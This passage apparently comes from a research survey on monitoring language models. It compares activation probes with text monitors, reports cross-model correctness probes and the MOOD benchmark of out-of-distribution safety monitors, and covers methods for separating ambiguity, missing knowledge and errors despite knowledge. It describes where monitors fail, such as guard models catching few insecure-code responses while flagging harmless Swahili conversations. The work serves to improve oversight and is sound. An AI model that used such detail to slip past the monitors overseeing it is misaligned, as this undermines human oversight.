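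Suppose a prompt lists ten prices and a budget, and the monitor must predict whether the model will answer "over budget". A text monitor that only counts words can't add the prices, so it does no better than chance. A probe does well if the activations contain the total, because the model has already done the arithmetic. A text monitor that adds up the prices itself would also do well.

The gain also does not show that the total causes the answer. The model might compute the total in one layer and base its answer on something else, such as a remark that the shopper spent too much. To test for a cause, a researcher would have to change the part of the activations that holds the total and see whether the answer changes.

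How much a probe seems to add depends on the monitor it is compared with. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems had an AUROC 0.16 higher than that of a classifier that read the model's written reasoning. Its lead over a score fitted to the entropy of the model's output was only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat probes in the usual setting, where the model has already written its answer.

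*Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes with a word-based classifier that reads the prompt. The probes did only slightly better than the classifier before the model wrote out its reasoning, but much better afterwards. *Why2Speak* takes this as a sign that information about the decision appears during the reasoning. That may be right, but by then the model had produced more text. Only a classifier that also read the reasoning could show whether the activations contained more information than the text.

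### Keeping the text and changing the model

An unlimited text monitor could match any probe by running a copy of the monitored model, but real monitors usually can't do this. It is therefore still worth asking whether the activations contain something specific to the monitored model. Researchers can test this by giving the same text to a second model and training a probe on the second model's activations.

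In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at the end of each question, before the models answered. They trained probes on these activations to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. A probe on that model's own activations was mostly no better than one on another model's, probably because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their success or failure matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

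The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. They gave no advantage on mathematical questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly reports that two larger models predicted each other's correctness about as well as their own when given only the questions.

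If the other model's activations work equally well, the alarm probably reflects how hard the question is for models of this kind. The monitored model may still be at fault, because both models may have learned the topic poorly from similar data. If the monitored model's own activations work better, they contain information specific to that model, perhaps about whether it recalled the fact.

### Conversations unlike the training data

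Testing a language model's monitor on unfamiliar situations is difficult because nobody outside the company that built the monitor knows exactly what it was trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid this problem by training their own monitors. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a training set of about 85,000 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, that leaves out several known kinds of failure. Seven test sets contain those failures. In four, the prompts are unusual, as with jailbreaks or tools that return errors. In the other three, the prompts are ordinary but the assistant's response is unusual, as with extreme flattery of the user.

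They trained a guard model, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and added OOD detectors. One measures the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-layer activations from those on safe training conversations. Another uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. The combined score is

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x),$$

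with the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce the number of familiar failures caught. All thresholds allow false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The harmless Swahili conversations in the last column are machine translations of such safe conversations:

| Monitor | Familiar failures caught | Unfamiliar failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 90.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
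| With perplexity | 91.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 91.1% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The middle column averages the seven unfamiliar sets. Feng and colleagues report an increase from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages also include the familiar failures.

The detectors helped overall, but their alarms did not reliably indicate harm. With the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation but only 1.8% of the conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code. A change of language apparently moved the guard model's activations much further than a security flaw did. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model's features had lost distinctions that its training didn't require.

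Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's record of normal activations cut its false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the monitor caught about as many failures as before. A developer who reads a few flagged conversations can therefore remove most false alarms of this kind. The benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't test whether the change also makes the monitor miss those.

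The combined score can raise an alarm because the user's prompt is unusual, because the assistant's response is unusual, or because the guard model detected a familiar kind of harm. Logging the two scores separately would help to identify alarms caused by familiar harms. Scoring the prompt before the assistant replies would help to distinguish an unusual prompt from an unusual response. The activations come from the guard model, so even a correct alarm is no direct evidence about the assistant's internal state.

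### Ambiguous questions

A wrong answer does not show its cause either. The question may be ambiguous, the model may lack the necessary fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to use it. Each cause has a different remedy, such as asking the user what they meant, looking up the fact or rephrasing the question.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, try to isolate ambiguity by rewriting the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", a language model generates clarifications $C$ that each name a country. The answering model then responds to every version, and its total uncertainty splits into two parts:

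$$H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{E_C\,H(Y \mid X, C)}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}.$$

This is the entropy formula for ensembles with clarifications in place of networks, so disagreement now measures the ambiguity of the question. Suppose a question has two equally likely clarifications. If the model gives one answer with probability 1 under the first and a different answer with probability 1 under the second, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it from ambiguity. If the model gives each of those answers with probability 1/2 under both clarifications, the total is still 1 bit, but none of it comes from ambiguity.

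On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks ambiguous questions, this score separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.72. The entropy of the answers without clarifications reached only 0.55. The method reached 0.90 with the dataset's own clarifications, so a large part of the error came from clarifications that missed the ambiguity.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) object in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the answers still depend on what the model knows. A question about when *The Office* ended could refer to the British or the American series. A model that knows only one date may give it for both, which makes the measured ambiguity zero. To test for this, they kept the questions and clarifications fixed and changed only the answering model. On AmbigQA, the AUROC differed by as much as 4.2 percentage points between a larger and a smaller model of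 the same family, so a measure meant to capture the question's ambiguity depended partly on the model.

Their alternative groups the clarifications by meaning and measures how varied the meanings are, without using answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.633 over three datasets, compared with 0.609 for the best method that uses answers. Both scores are weak, and the new method still relies on a language model to generate the possible meanings.

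### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) treats this randomness as a separate source of uncertainty. A single wrong answer may therefore be due to chance, so researchers have to ask the same question repeatedly to find out what a model has learned.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three models each question six times. If no answer was correct, they concluded the model lacked the fact. If all six were correct, they asked again with a changed prompt, and counted a wrong answer as an error made despite knowing the fact. They set aside questions with mixed results. One model correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when prompted to be factual and precise. Across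 the prompt changes, 4–24% of answers to known questions became wrong.

Adding an instruction to answer factually corrected 9–51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but no more than about 3% of those from missing knowledge. An error despite knowledge still involves both the prompt and the model, since the model answered the original prompt correctly. Among questions that two models both knew, only 10–36% of all the errors either made were shared, so such errors depend heavily on the particular model.

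In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases to make a similar distinction. If any rewording with the same meaning gets the right answer, they conclude that the model has access to the fact. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels stopped changing much after about ten paraphrases. Among errors detected by seven uncertainty-based methods, attempts at correction fixed about 30% when the model had access to the fact, but only 4% of confabulations.

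This rule is generous to the model, because one lucky guess counts as access. If a model guesses correctly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is 40% with ten independent attempts and 79% with thirty. The labels also depend on the instructions. When the researchers let the models answer "I don't know", the share of errors they classed as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the labels as diagnostics rather than fixed properties of a model.

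Researchers can also ask the model for the relevant facts directly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that require choosing between two scientists, and asked separately about the fact that ruled out one scientist and the fact that fitted the other. In one setting, a Claude model answered both factual questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist. At most 5.5% of errors occurred because the model knew neither fact.

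All these methods diagnose an error by asking more questions and comparing the replies with a known answer, which a monitor in operation doesn't have. Simhi and colleagues tested whether activations could replace the extra questions. They trained a probe to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from missing knowledge. Its accuracy was 60–70% when the prompt contained examples of wrong answers and about 50% with milder changes, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some evidence about the cause of an error, but a monitor relying on this probe would often get the cause wrong.
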